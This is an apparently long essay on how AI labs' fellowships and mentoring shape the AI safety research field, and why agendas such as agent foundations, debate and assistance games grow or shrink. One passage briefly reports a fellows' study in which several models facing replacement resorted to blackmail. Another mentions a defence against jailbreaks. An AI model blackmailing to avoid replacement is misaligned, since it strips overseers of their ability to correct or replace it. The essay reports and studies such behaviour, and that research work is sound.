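1. Labs supply mentors, computing and job offers.
2. Fellows foresee the job offers.
3. They choose streams and projects that a lab can assess.
4. Other agendas lose applicants.

There is good evidence that labs supply these things and that fellows know it, but much less evidence that this changes what fellows choose or draws applicants away from other agendas.

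### What the labs offer

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Anthropic staff pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose one and shape it with a mentor. Each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, nearly twice the $8,000 that MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship.

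Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. The figure for the first cohort was reportedly more than 40%, but Anthropic had planned that cohort for only 10 to 15 people, so five to seven hires would have been enough to reach that rate. The newer figure covers far more people and would mean at least 70 hires if all 200 had finished the programme. Anthropic does not give separate rates for its later cohorts.

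These rates don't show that the fellowship got anyone a job. Anthropic presumably picks fellows for many of the qualities it wants in employees, and some fellows could have been hired directly. Still, an applicant who wants to work at Anthropic has good reason to find the odds attractive.

In April 2026, OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, ways to reduce harm at scale, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. OpenAI is especially interested in technically strong work based on evidence, and expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing resources and a mentor, and can work remotely or from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley.

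OpenAI says it wants to support independent research and develop "the next generation of talent", but its announcement doesn't mention jobs after the fellowship. The first cohort finishes in February 2027, so there is no hiring rate yet to compare with Anthropic's. But fellows will spend almost five months working closely with OpenAI staff, who could later recommend them.

Labs also run streams inside MATS. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's stream listed 11 mentors and OpenAI's provisionally listed 18. Google DeepMind also had mentors. MATS has not published the share of its mentors who work for labs, but if the autumn cohort had about 100 mentors, as the summer one did, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would have supplied nearly 30%.

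MATS's figures from winter 2023-24 imply that people at labs were already mentoring about a third of its fellows. This share can't be compared directly with the 2026 estimate, which counts mentors rather than fellows, because a mentor may take several fellows or share one.

Lab mentors have a lot of control over which questions fellows research. Most fellows in OpenAI's stream work on something that fits a mentor's current research, and the mentors care more about a specific shared interest than about broad enthusiasm. Some Google DeepMind mentors offer a list of projects for teams of two or three. In its description of the autumn empirical track, MATS warns those mentors' applicants not to expect to work on their own ideas. Another Google DeepMind mentor proposes about five projects but will consider a fellow's own idea if it is promising and fits the mentor's interests.

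According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, Anthropic also designed a work test for the summer 2026 selection process. MATS found almost no relation between applicants' results on the test and their central scores, but the people who took it already had similar central scores, which makes a relation hard to detect. For its autumn stream, Anthropic was looking for people who can "run a lot of experiments quickly", which a lab can check in a few days.

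### Whether fellows choose with a job in mind

MATS tells applicants that people in Anthropic's stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. An earlier MATS advertisement mentioned more than 200 alumni working at a list of employers, with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI named first. The list also included the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and several non-profits, so the figure doesn't show how many alumni worked at labs.

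At least one fellow saw MATS partly as a route to a job. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), someone who got into OpenAI's stream with no machine-learning experience on their CV called MATS "one of the best pathways to AI safety positions". They also recommended it to people who want to make an immediate difference.

In winter 2023-24, MATS asked fellows which organisations they wanted to meet at a careers fair. Only 23 answered, and their top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the comments on MATS's retrospective, the policy researcher who had argued for more governance mentors found this striking and suspected that most fellows could do more good at a government AI safety institute, at METR or in a new organisation.

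MATS replied that most of the cohort worked on interpretability, oversight or control, and that labs had some of the best teams in those areas. More people in the field had also come to believe that the most useful alignment research would happen at labs, and founders were finding it hard to raise money. Fellows generally liked the idea of working for a government institute or an evaluations group, but preferred to continue their current agenda. MATS thought this was perhaps unsurprising, since the fellows had competed hard for a place to work on it.

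MATS's explanation is that fellows choose an agenda first, then want to join a lab because it employs people who work on that agenda. The commenter agreed that this happens, but thought that some people also take up the research labs do because they want to work at one. The careers fair survey can't separate these explanations because it took place after fellows had chosen their streams.

MATS then accepted that money and status might partly attract some fellows to labs, but pointed out that mentors had rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing the risks from AI. Another commenter was not reassured, because many of those mentors had chosen to work at labs themselves.

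MATS then found that lab mentors had given their fellows an average of 7.3 for commitment, while other mentors had given theirs 8.0. Among fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or more. MATS suggested that lab mentors judged more strictly, had less committed fellows, or, most likely, both. The commenter thought that less committed fellows were a much more likely explanation than stricter judging.

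If the commenter is right, lab streams may attract more people who mainly want a good job. But only about 15% of the cohort, fewer than ten people, scored 5 or less, so a few fellows could account for the difference. People who want lab jobs also don't always get them. In the small group MATS followed after its spring 2024 extension, nobody who had planned to join a lab had clearly done so five months later.

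Showing that other agendas lose applicants is harder still. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the summer 2026 numbers by track. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,683 selected the empirical track and 687 selected theory, so at least 167 selected both. Nearly a third were willing to consider theory.

Selecting theory didn't obviously hurt applicants' chances, either. Among applicants who reached the final stage, 33% of those who selected theory were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 23% of empirical applicants. Some of the theory applicants may have been ranked only by empirical streams, because the totals cover every stream each person applied to.

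Selecting a track on a form also takes very little effort. When the same applicants chose particular streams, far fewer applied to Demski or Richard Ngo than to Lee Sharkey's interpretability stream. They may have avoided work that labs don't hire for, but they may also have simply preferred experiments or lacked the necessary mathematics. A single year of applications can't show that theory has lost applicants.

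MATS could use data it already has to test whether applicants prefer mentors at AI companies because they could lead to jobs. If applicants consistently ranked AI control streams with company mentors above AI control streams with other mentors, the agenda itself couldn't explain the preference. Analysts would have to account for how well known each mentor was and how much computing each stream offered. They could also ask applicants which stream they would choose if no mentor could offer them a job.

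### What employers and funders wanted

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the skills the field lacked. It sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors link experiments to theory and use their own view of the problem to decide what is worth studying. Amplifiers have enough technical knowledge to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

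Safety teams at labs mostly wanted experienced iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments and questions. Small non-profits also wanted iterators, and many had formed around one connector's ideas and had little need for another. Several interviewees said something like "50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". Academics valued connectors more than labs or small non-profits did, but they too mainly wanted iterators.

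Funders of independent researchers had similar preferences. They thought there were plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on a fairly small number of existing directions, such as MATS mentors' agendas, rather than many speculative new ones. A newcomer who avoided labs to develop an original agenda could therefore also have had trouble getting a grant. MATS decided to favour iterators when choosing fellows, but to give connectors time to develop without judging them too much on short-term results.

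One reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious problem with the interviews, because an existing organisation hires for the agenda it already pursues, while a new agenda may mostly benefit organisations that don't exist yet. MATS acknowledged that it had deliberately said little about what founders would need.

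Teichman's interviews for MATS in late 2025 found that employers still strongly preferred iterators. But most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday experimental work. Over two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks and more people with research taste and strategic judgement. MATS added that training people to set agendas might do more for the field than adding people to existing ones.

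The two sets of interviews are an imperfect before-and-after comparison. In 2024, MATS described connectors as people who link theory and experiments, but in the later report it described them as people who "create entirely new research paradigms". Both reports also summarise interviewers' impressions instead of counting answers. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report held up, MATS replied that it had not done so formally. Its impression was that labs still wanted iterators but increasingly hoped for ones with exceptional research taste, or for people who could do both jobs.

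If employers are right about automation, a fellow who chooses a quick experimental project to impress a lab may be practising skills that labs will soon need much less. But advising all newcomers to become connectors would be risky, because interviewees in 2024 mostly valued connectors who already had experience. One complained that there were a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Organisations that expect to need original thinkers by the end of 2027 may still not hire unproven ones.

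Hiring practices also favour work that others can judge quickly. Some organisations in the later interviews wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. A fellow can build and test a small monitor in four weeks, but will probably not get far with a new account of what makes an AI system trustworthy.

### Access to models and the needs of companies

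In the same discussion of the winter 2023-24 cohort, Neel Nanda defended fellows' interest in labs, while acknowledging an obvious bias as a Google DeepMind employee. Nanda argued that whoever builds human-level AI needs an excellent alignment team, that some alignment work requires direct access to the most advanced models, and that labs are good places to learn engineering early in a career. On this view, lab mentors lead newcomers to where their work can make the most difference.

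Some fellows' work has influenced what a lab does. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The method needs only a handful of examples to block whole classes of similar attacks. Anthropic made it a key part of the stricter protections it applies to models that could help people cause serious harm. An independent researcher could have invented the same method but would have had more trouble getting a company to adopt it.

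Anthropic's fellows have also produced work that is useful outside the company. They released software that traces some of the internal steps a language model takes to reach an answer, and other researchers can use it on the models it supports. Fellows also placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict between goals, some models from several labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish this result if it wanted only flattering research.

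However, a fellowship with a lab mentor doesn't always include access to the lab's internal systems. OpenAI's safety fellows get credits to use its models but no internal access, so they may be able to run much the same experiments as an outsider with a similar budget. Their main advantage is a mentor who knows which problems come up inside the company. Fellows who are later hired may still not work on product safeguards. Teichman found that labs mostly fill those jobs with engineers they already employ, and hire from fellowships for research.

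Lab mentors also bring projects that address their employers' problems. The projects in OpenAI's autumn stream include defences against people who abuse its services through throwaway accounts, work on models' personalities, and tools for putting safety research into products. These are reasonable things to study, and some may matter a great deal as AI agents do more work unsupervised. But a company has more reason to pay for research that makes its models safer to sell than for research into whether anyone should build them. The commenter who worried about mentors' ratings made a related point, that lab researchers' jobs depend on their not concluding that working there does harm.

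Labs also hire people who developed their agendas elsewhere, so they do not simply replace other agendas with their own. Fabien Roger worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped to establish AI control, and now mentors fellows on control at Anthropic. Kyle Fish co-founded Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, before leading Anthropic's work on the same question. Newcomers can now learn either subject from a mentor at a lab, though neither depended on a lab to get started.

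There is stronger evidence that labs influence which experiments fellows do than that they draw people away from theory. Fellows in lab streams mostly choose from mentors' projects, so a company's priorities affect their work even if no fellow wants a job there. Whether those priorities are good for the field depends on the project. Research on monitoring AI agents may need knowledge that labs have, while research on agent foundations gains little from access to a company's newest model.

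Jobs also make it harder to measure a mentor's influence. A fellow who joins a lab and stays on the mentor's agenda may have come to believe in it, or may just be doing what the employer pays for. One way to tell is to study mentors who change employers, such as Tomek Korbak, who worked at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute before mentoring at OpenAI. If former fellows keep to a mentor's agenda after the mentor or fellow leaves the company, the job is a less likely explanation. If they switch to their new team's agenda, the employer probably had more influence than the mentor.

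## Agendas that shrink when no one trains successors

An agenda with an excellent mentor and a steady supply of fellows can still die out when the mentor stops working on it. To last, it needs former fellows who keep working on it and train new researchers.

### A replacement model

A simple model estimates how many new mentors each mentor leaves behind on the same agenda:

new mentors per mentor = fellows trained a year × years active × share who keep the agenda × share of those who become mentors

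Suppose a mentor trains three fellows a year for five years, 40% of them keep the agenda, and 10% of those who keep it become mentors. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

3 × 5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.6

Ten mentors would leave six successors, and those six would leave between three and four. If 70% of fellows kept the agenda instead, each mentor would leave 1.05 successors and the agenda would hold steady. The break-even rate is about 67%.

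The four factors multiply, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. A popular agenda can therefore grow even if it loses nearly everyone it trains. Neel Nanda has had about 60 fellows at MATS, so only one in 60 needs to become a mentor on the same agenda to replace him. The mentor in the example, with 15 fellows, needs one in 15.

Small agendas also depend on luck. With 70% retention, each of a mentor's 15 fellows has a 7% chance of becoming a mentor on the agenda. If their careers are independent, an agenda with one mentor has a 34% chance of ending up with no successors, even if its ideas are good and its training works. With three such mentors, the chance is 4%.

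The model leaves out people who join an agenda by reading published work. If each mentor trains 0.6 successors and two more mentors per generation are self-taught, the agenda settles at five mentors instead of dying out. The model also assumes the shares are fixed, although a shrinking agenda probably offers fewer jobs, which would make fellows less likely to stay. It counts only mentors, so it would miss an agenda with many researchers who never teach.

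### Other reasons for decline

A lack of successors is one of at least five reasons why an agenda might shrink, and each should leave different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained successors | Able people want to join and could get funding, but nobody has room to supervise them. Work picks up when a new mentor starts. |
| The idea failed | Researchers publish a proof or repeated results against a central hope. People leave for this reason even when they could afford to stay. |
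| Funding ended | Researchers lose their posts while still wanting to continue, and go back to the work when they get a new grant. |
| The founder changed view | The founder explains the change before cutting the work, while others on the agenda still believe in it. |
| Newer AI systems made the question moot | Researchers find that companies are building a different kind of system from the one they had planned for, or engineers solve the problem in their ordinary work. |

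An agenda can shrink for several reasons at once. A founder who decides that an idea has failed may stop funding it, and then nobody trains successors. Dated statements from the people involved help establish what happened first, though a researcher who lost a job has some reason to blame a lack of money, and a funder has some reason to blame the idea.

Headcounts can show whether an agenda has shrunk. Arb Research estimates them in full-time equivalents, most recently in 2025. The table compares some of its 2025 estimates with those in the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*.

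| Agenda | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| The Alignment Research Center's work on explaining neural networks | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| AI control | 9 | 5–50 |
| Iterative alignment | 1,000+ | 500+ |

The three theoretical agendas in the table stayed small. Control probably grew, since the 2024 entry names one organisation working on it, Redwood Research, and the 2025 entry names five. But the reviewers' estimates are rough, so an agenda could grow from two people to nine and stay in the 1–10 range. Iterative alignment appears to have halved, more likely because the reviewers counted differently than because hundreds of people left.

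### Agent foundations after MIRI

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, then turned in 2017 to a new line of research that needed more engineering. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that this newer research had "largely failed". Agent foundations work continued on a smaller scale. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but MIRI "didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team".

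In the early 2024 update, MIRI still promised to continue alignment research. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that the team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but they grew more pessimistic about getting significant results in time because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

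These statements mainly point to a change of view by MIRI's leaders. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt AI development. According to the strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky went further and believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, but should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Leaders who believe this have little reason to train successors on any technical agenda.

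A shortage of money is a weaker explanation. According to a summary attached to MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update, the institute had about two years of spending in reserve. Keeping the team would have reduced that, but MIRI could probably have afforded it for a while. A staff member gave a different reason in the comments on the June newsletter, writing that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good overall that the work existed.

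Lisa Thiergart, the former Team Shard fellow who had become a research lead at MIRI, added a note to the strategy update disagreeing with the new priorities. Thiergart thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted it to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support regulation.

The researchers had not given up either. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski described being out of work for a little over a month, with no grant yet. People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue roughly the same research, and Demski mostly planned to. The immediate problem was funding, which Demski needed because MIRI's leaders had changed their minds.

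MIRI's secrecy may have made the agenda harder to pass on. Demski thought secret research progressed much more slowly because it got less feedback. Outsiders also have less to read when research is secret, so fewer of them can teach themselves the agenda. Demski planned to publish more and hold some research calls in public.

Other people have since begun training newcomers to the agenda. Arb Research's 2025 list includes eight people in agent foundations. Five of them were already on the 2024 list as part of Alex Altair's Dovetail team, which has since run its own fellowship. Demski's main question now has a separate entry, "tiling agents", with an estimated one to ten full-time researchers. The question is when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties such as safety. According to Demski, the difficulty is how one mind can trust another that is at least as intelligent and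 that it can't predict in detail.

In summer 2026, several times as many people applied to Demski's MATS stream as Demski ranked. A lack of mentors may be limiting how far agent foundations can recover, though it does not seem to have caused the decline at MIRI.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy is trying to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems, and defines what it would mean for one agent to be aligned with another. Infra-Bayesianism, which Thomas Larsen was studying before MATS, is part of this agenda. Arb Research estimated that the agenda had three full-time researchers in both 2024 and 2025, so it has not grown, though it has not collapsed either.

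Kosoy's agenda has had some success in training newcomers. ALTER (2024), a review by an Israeli non-profit that was separating from this line of work, lists four pieces of research and a set of introductory lectures. It credits two of the four to newcomers, both MATS fellows. One piece is about how long certain abstract machines take to do a computation, and the other is about bargaining between agents. It is unclear whether either fellow stayed on the agenda.

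The agenda had little funding in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 review found $123,000 in publicly announced grants for those years, or $41,000 for each of the three researchers. By 2025, the agenda's funders included the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and ARIA, a British government research agency. If lack of money kept the agenda small, it should grow over the next few years. If it stays at three people despite better funding, a shortage of mentors or of convincing results becomes a more likely explanation.

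Some people who know this kind of theory well doubt the ideas. Both reviews list a critique of Kosoy's agenda by Dávid Matolcsi, who was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center in 2024 and had also published a critique of that group's agenda by the end of 2025. One critic doesn't show that either agenda has failed, but reasoned criticism from someone who has worked on similar problems is better evidence of failure than a small headcount. The two MATS fellows could also provide evidence by explaining why they continued or stopped.

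With so few people, the agenda depends heavily on Kosoy. Even if her fellows were as likely to stay and become mentors as those in the more favourable example above, there would be a one-in-three chance that none took over.

### Assistance games

The off-switch problem that Stuart Russell's group analysed is a simple assistance game, in which a machine must help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The 2024 review estimates that at least ten people worked full-time on assistance games and the related problem of learning what people value. It also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as an industrialised form of this work.

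On that view, engineers took up part of Russell's problem, and far more people now work on it than Russell's group could have trained. But they left out an important part, the uncertainty that gave Russell's robot a reason to wait. Companies typically use people's judgements to build one fixed estimate of what people like, then train the model to score well on it.

Researchers are still working on the original problem. Shallow Review's entry on *Assistance games, assistive agents* names five researchers, including Russell and Anca Dragan. One of the recent papers it lists, co-authored by Dragan, is about training language-model agents to empower people. Arb Research puts related papers under other agendas. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber and colleagues, is under corrigibility, the study of how to make AI systems accept correction, and Sven Neth's *Off-Switching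 Not Guaranteed* is under agent foundations. Counting only the people listed under "assistance games" would leave out researchers who work on the same questions under another name.

A shortage of mentors probably doesn't explain the agenda's small size. Many of Russell's former students became mentors, but few kept the agenda. The arrival of capable language models probably drew many of them away, though only those who left could confirm this.

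### Debate after its first team left

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate at OpenAI in 2018. Two AI systems argue for competing answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that a true claim is ultimately easier to defend than a false one, so the judge can get reliable answers from systems that know much more than the judge does.

All three had left OpenAI by early 2021. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter describes an exodus from the company in 2020 after concerns about its commitment to alignment. People who leave for that reason can continue their research elsewhere, and Irving went on to work on debate at DeepMind and later at the UK AI Security Institute.

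By 2024, several groups were working on debate. At Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras were developing the theory and running experiments. A group around Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez at Anthropic contributed to a study showing that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving published a new form of debate, and the UK AI Security Institute sketched how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

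Neither of Arb Research's reviews gives a headcount for debate, but the 2025 review estimates that five to ten people work on a related agenda at the UK institute. Irving and others there are trying to prove that a safety process would work if it had enough data, computing power and training time. The debate safety case is one result of this agenda.

Debate also recovered from evidence that might have looked like failure. The 2024 review lists a 2022 critique described as "it doesn't work right now", but better language models have since given researchers more capable debaters to test. Another critique concerns obfuscation, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument too complicated for the other side to find the flaw. The new form of debate is partly an attempt to deal with this problem. If funders had treated the 2022 result as final, they would have given up on debate before researchers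 could test it properly.

OpenAI's original team did not need to train all of its successors. One founder kept working on the idea, other researchers could read about it, and organisations with money wanted a way to supervise more capable systems. The learning-theoretic agenda has had fewer of these advantages, because its mathematics takes longer to learn and is harder to test on a language model.

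### Too few places or too few results

A commenter on MATS's 2024 hiring report argued that the most useful direct contributions to alignment would come from new ideas outside the main research directions. The commenter wanted able newcomers to attempt such work, but thought the field strongly discouraged them through how it allocated money, attention and collaborators.

MATS largely disagreed about where the most useful contributions would come from, but it agreed that able newcomers had few mentors, jobs or grants that would let them develop as theoretical researchers. It added that such people take a long time to become productive. It encouraged anyone who disliked this to found organisations, mentor people, publish concrete agendas or persuade funders to change their priorities.

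The commenter thought the shortage sustained itself. Funders rely partly on their sense of what the field considers important, and few people talk about giving a promising young researcher three years to think without a plan. Newcomers see no money for this and don't attempt it. Funders then see few people seeking such grants, which seems to confirm that the grants aren't needed.

Another participant imagined a field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability and ten in agent foundations. Almost all the jobs, money and project ideas would be in interpretability, and most researchers would probably call it the most promising direction. A programme that trained people for the available jobs would preserve that imbalance, whether or not it was a good one.

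Even with much more money to give away, MATS was not sure that unconditional stipends would be a good use of it if newcomers had no mentors or useful feedback. Suitable mentors are hard to find in universities too. One commenter was somewhat familiar with about a dozen of the professors on a list of academics interested in the dangers of AI, and guessed that only one or two of them would really support a student who wanted to explore.

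The opposing view is that theoretical agendas shrank because they produced too little. MIRI lent this view some support in its strategy update, where it acknowledged that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". Another participant in the discussion of MATS's report defended experiments by arguing that the most useful research often starts when a person tries something very simple and gets a surprising result. Theorists usually have fewer chances to be surprised like this, so they may spend years on a mistake that an experiment would have exposed in weeks.

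However, MIRI's strategy update also criticizes work outside theory, describing most of the field's work as missing the central difficulties or assuming them away. Someone who accepts MIRI's judgement on agent foundations should therefore also accept its low opinion of much of the experimental work that replaced it. One MIRI employee, commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and thought many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Although they were speaking about their own employer, they were willing to admit failures, and said the later research push had led to essentially nothing.

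Both explanations could be partly right, since an agenda with three researchers will produce less than one with 300, and funders may then take its small output as a reason to keep it small. Total output is therefore a poor basis for comparing agendas. Output per researcher per year would be fairer, although people would still disagree about how much a theorem is worth.

A funder could learn more about why an agenda is shrinking by paying an established theorist to take three fellows a year for five years, and guaranteeing each fellow's salary for a few years afterwards. If most of the 15 fellows stayed and some began to mentor, a shortage of training places was probably holding the agenda back. If most left despite the guaranteed salary because they thought the agenda's questions were leading nowhere, its lack of results would be the better explanation.

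## Whether mentor lineages narrow or steady the field's research portfolio

Paying a theorist to train fellows might keep one agenda alive, but whether the money is well spent depends on what everyone else is working on. A field's portfolio is how its people and money are spread across its agendas. It is narrow if most people work on a few agendas. It is also narrow if people work on many agendas that share an assumption, because they will all fail if the assumption is false.

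### Measuring a portfolio

The effective number of agendas is a measure of crowding:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of each agenda)

If four agendas each have a quarter of the people, the effective number of agendas is 4. If one has 85% and the other three have 5% each, it is about 1.4.

MATS published enough about its winter 2024-25 cohort to calculate this at three stages, treating each of its five tracks as one agenda:

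| Group | People | Largest track | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to mentor | 86 | Interpretability, 28% | 4.78 |
| Accepted as mentors | 38 | Oversight and control, 29% | 4.72 |
| Fellows | 77 | Oversight and control, 31% | 4.38 |

For the fellows, the squares of 24, 18, 17, 10 and 8 add up to 1,353, and 77² ÷ 1,353 = 4.38.

The choice of mentors changed which track was largest but hardly affected how even the tracks were in size. Most of the drop in evenness came later, because some mentors took more fellows than others.

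The cohort a year earlier was probably more concentrated, with 44% of fellows in interpretability and 17% in oversight or control. Even if three other tracks had shared the remaining 39% equally, the effective number of tracks would have been only 3.7. If the categories are comparable between the two years, MATS staff broadened the programme's portfolio within a year by choosing different mentors.

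These figures may make MATS look more evenly spread than it is, because the effective number can't exceed 5 with five tracks, and the fellows' 4.38 is close to that limit. MATS calls the tracks coarse. The agency track combined researchers who may agree on very little, and two streams in another track could have been running nearly the same experiments. If every track had contained three agendas of equal size, the fellows' figure would have been about 13. If all the streams in a track were testing versions of one idea, counting that track as one agenda would be correct.

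Nobody has published a recent count that would let us reliably calculate the effective number of agendas for the whole field. Arb Research's 2025 estimates come closest, but ranges such as 5–50 people for control are too wide. The estimates do show how misleading a long list of agendas can be. If iterative alignment had 500 people and 69 other agendas had seven each, the list would have 70 entries, but the effective number would be about 3.8.

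Researchers also disagree about which work counts as direct alignment research. *PSA*, a forum post, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It lists the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers among the few who do. A commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervising models, on how training generalises and on interpretability. The commenter thought lessons from today's systems would probably remain useful as AI becomes more powerful.

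Many agendas share the disputed assumption that methods that work on current models will keep working on much more capable ones. If it is false, a large part of the portfolio could fail at once. Nate Soares expects something like this. He thinks a system's abilities will at some point start to generalise much better than its alignment does, which would break many of its earlier safety properties, and that current research proposals mostly neglect the problem. The commenter on *PSA* was more hopeful, but thought the field underrated foundational work and saw a real chance that other methods would break down during very fast AI progress.

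A shared assumption can matter more than the number of agendas. Suppose five agendas each have a 20% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Suppose instead that all five depend on the same assumption, which has a 25% chance of being true, and that if it is true, each independently has an 80% chance of success. Each agenda still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 25%, even though the effective number of agendas is 5 in both cases.

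In 2022 SERI said it supported many agendas in order to "decorrelate failure", so it wanted them to be independent as well as varied. A programme can't tell whether its agendas are independent by counting its tracks. It would need to ask mentors which assumptions must hold for their work to help, and look for assumptions that recur across tracks.

### How scientists might divide their labour

In the late 1950s the historian Thomas Kuhn described an "essential tension" in science between tradition and innovation. Scientists who commit to a shared tradition can work on it in depth, and they notice when a result doesn't fit. But science also needs people who will break with the tradition. Kuhn was mostly thinking of mature sciences, whereas alignment researchers have no single tradition to commit to. Each mentor lineage is more like a small tradition, so a newcomer can be loyal to a mentor's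 way of thinking while the field stays divided.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a community should divide its people between rival methods. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches, A and B, and the chance that each works depends on the number of people, n, working on it:

chance for A = 0.6 × n ÷ (n + 2)

chance for B = 0.3 × n ÷ (n + 2)

Approach A is more likely to succeed than approach B when the same number of people work on each. If all ten people in a group choose A, the chance of success is 50%. If seven choose A and three choose B, the chance that at least one approach works is 56%. The group therefore does worse when everyone picks the more promising approach.

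Kitcher argued, surprisingly, that ambition can produce the better division of researchers between approaches. Suppose ten researchers can work on approach A or B, and those on a successful approach share a fixed prize. If everyone works on A, each can expect 5% of the prize, but the first person to switch to B can expect 10%. People keep switching until nobody gains by it, which can happen with seven on A and three on B.

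Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) point out in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that the scientists in Kitcher's and Michael Strevens's models already have information about each project's chances of success. Alignment researchers have no agreed estimates of those chances. Their rewards also work differently, because nobody can yet be rewarded for having aligned a superintelligence, and a crowded agenda may offer a newcomer more jobs and mentors than an empty one. Ambition, which reduces crowding in Kitcher's model, could therefore increase it in alignment.

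Weisberg and Muldoon built a model in which scientists don't know the odds. They placed simulated scientists on a grid of 101 by 101 squares, each representing one approach to a topic. Most squares were worthless, but two hills contained approaches that would yield important results. The scientists could move only to nearby squares, and they used one of three rules:

- Controls ignored everyone else and moved uphill when they could.
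- Followers preferred neighbouring squares that others had already explored and found valuable.
- Mavericks preferred squares that nobody had explored.

Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, but half of those runs took more than 2,500 rounds. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in an average of 80 rounds. Ten followers never found both, and even 200 followers found both in only 12% of runs. Many followers walked in circles along trails that they or others had made.

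A few mavericks also seemed to help followers. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had explored 17% of the valuable squares. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks, the group explored 28% in half the time. They suggested that a few mavericks among many followers might be best in practice, since original work probably takes more resources.

Weisberg and Muldoon's model of followers and mavericks can't support much advice about alignment, even though a mentor's fellows may seem like followers and independent researchers like mavericks. In the model, research uses no resources, and scientists learn an approach's true value whenever they try it and can tell when they are moving towards better ones. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* identifies errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions and argues that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy.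 It also extends the model and recommends scepticism about the benefits of learning from others when the problem is complex.

Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, objected that the original model seemed to imply that everyone should be an explorer, and attributed this to implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's own model, dividing labour helps only if scientists are flexible enough to change topic and know enough about work unlike their own. This is a more useful warning for mentored programmes, because a field could have dozens of separate lineages and gain little from them if their members never changed topic or read each other's work.

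### Too much agreement and too little

Zollman's *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007) found that a group of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, though they take longer to agree.

In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. They use whichever they believe is better, then update their beliefs with their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Suppose the new drug is better but has an unlucky run of results. If every doctor hears about those results, they may all go back to the old drug, and nobody will collect the data that would reveal their mistake. If each doctor hears from only two others, some will probably keep using the new drug long enough to show that it is better.

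An agenda can stay abandoned because the people who leave it stop producing the evidence that could change their minds. AI safety via debate survived an early negative result partly because several groups kept working on it until better models were available.

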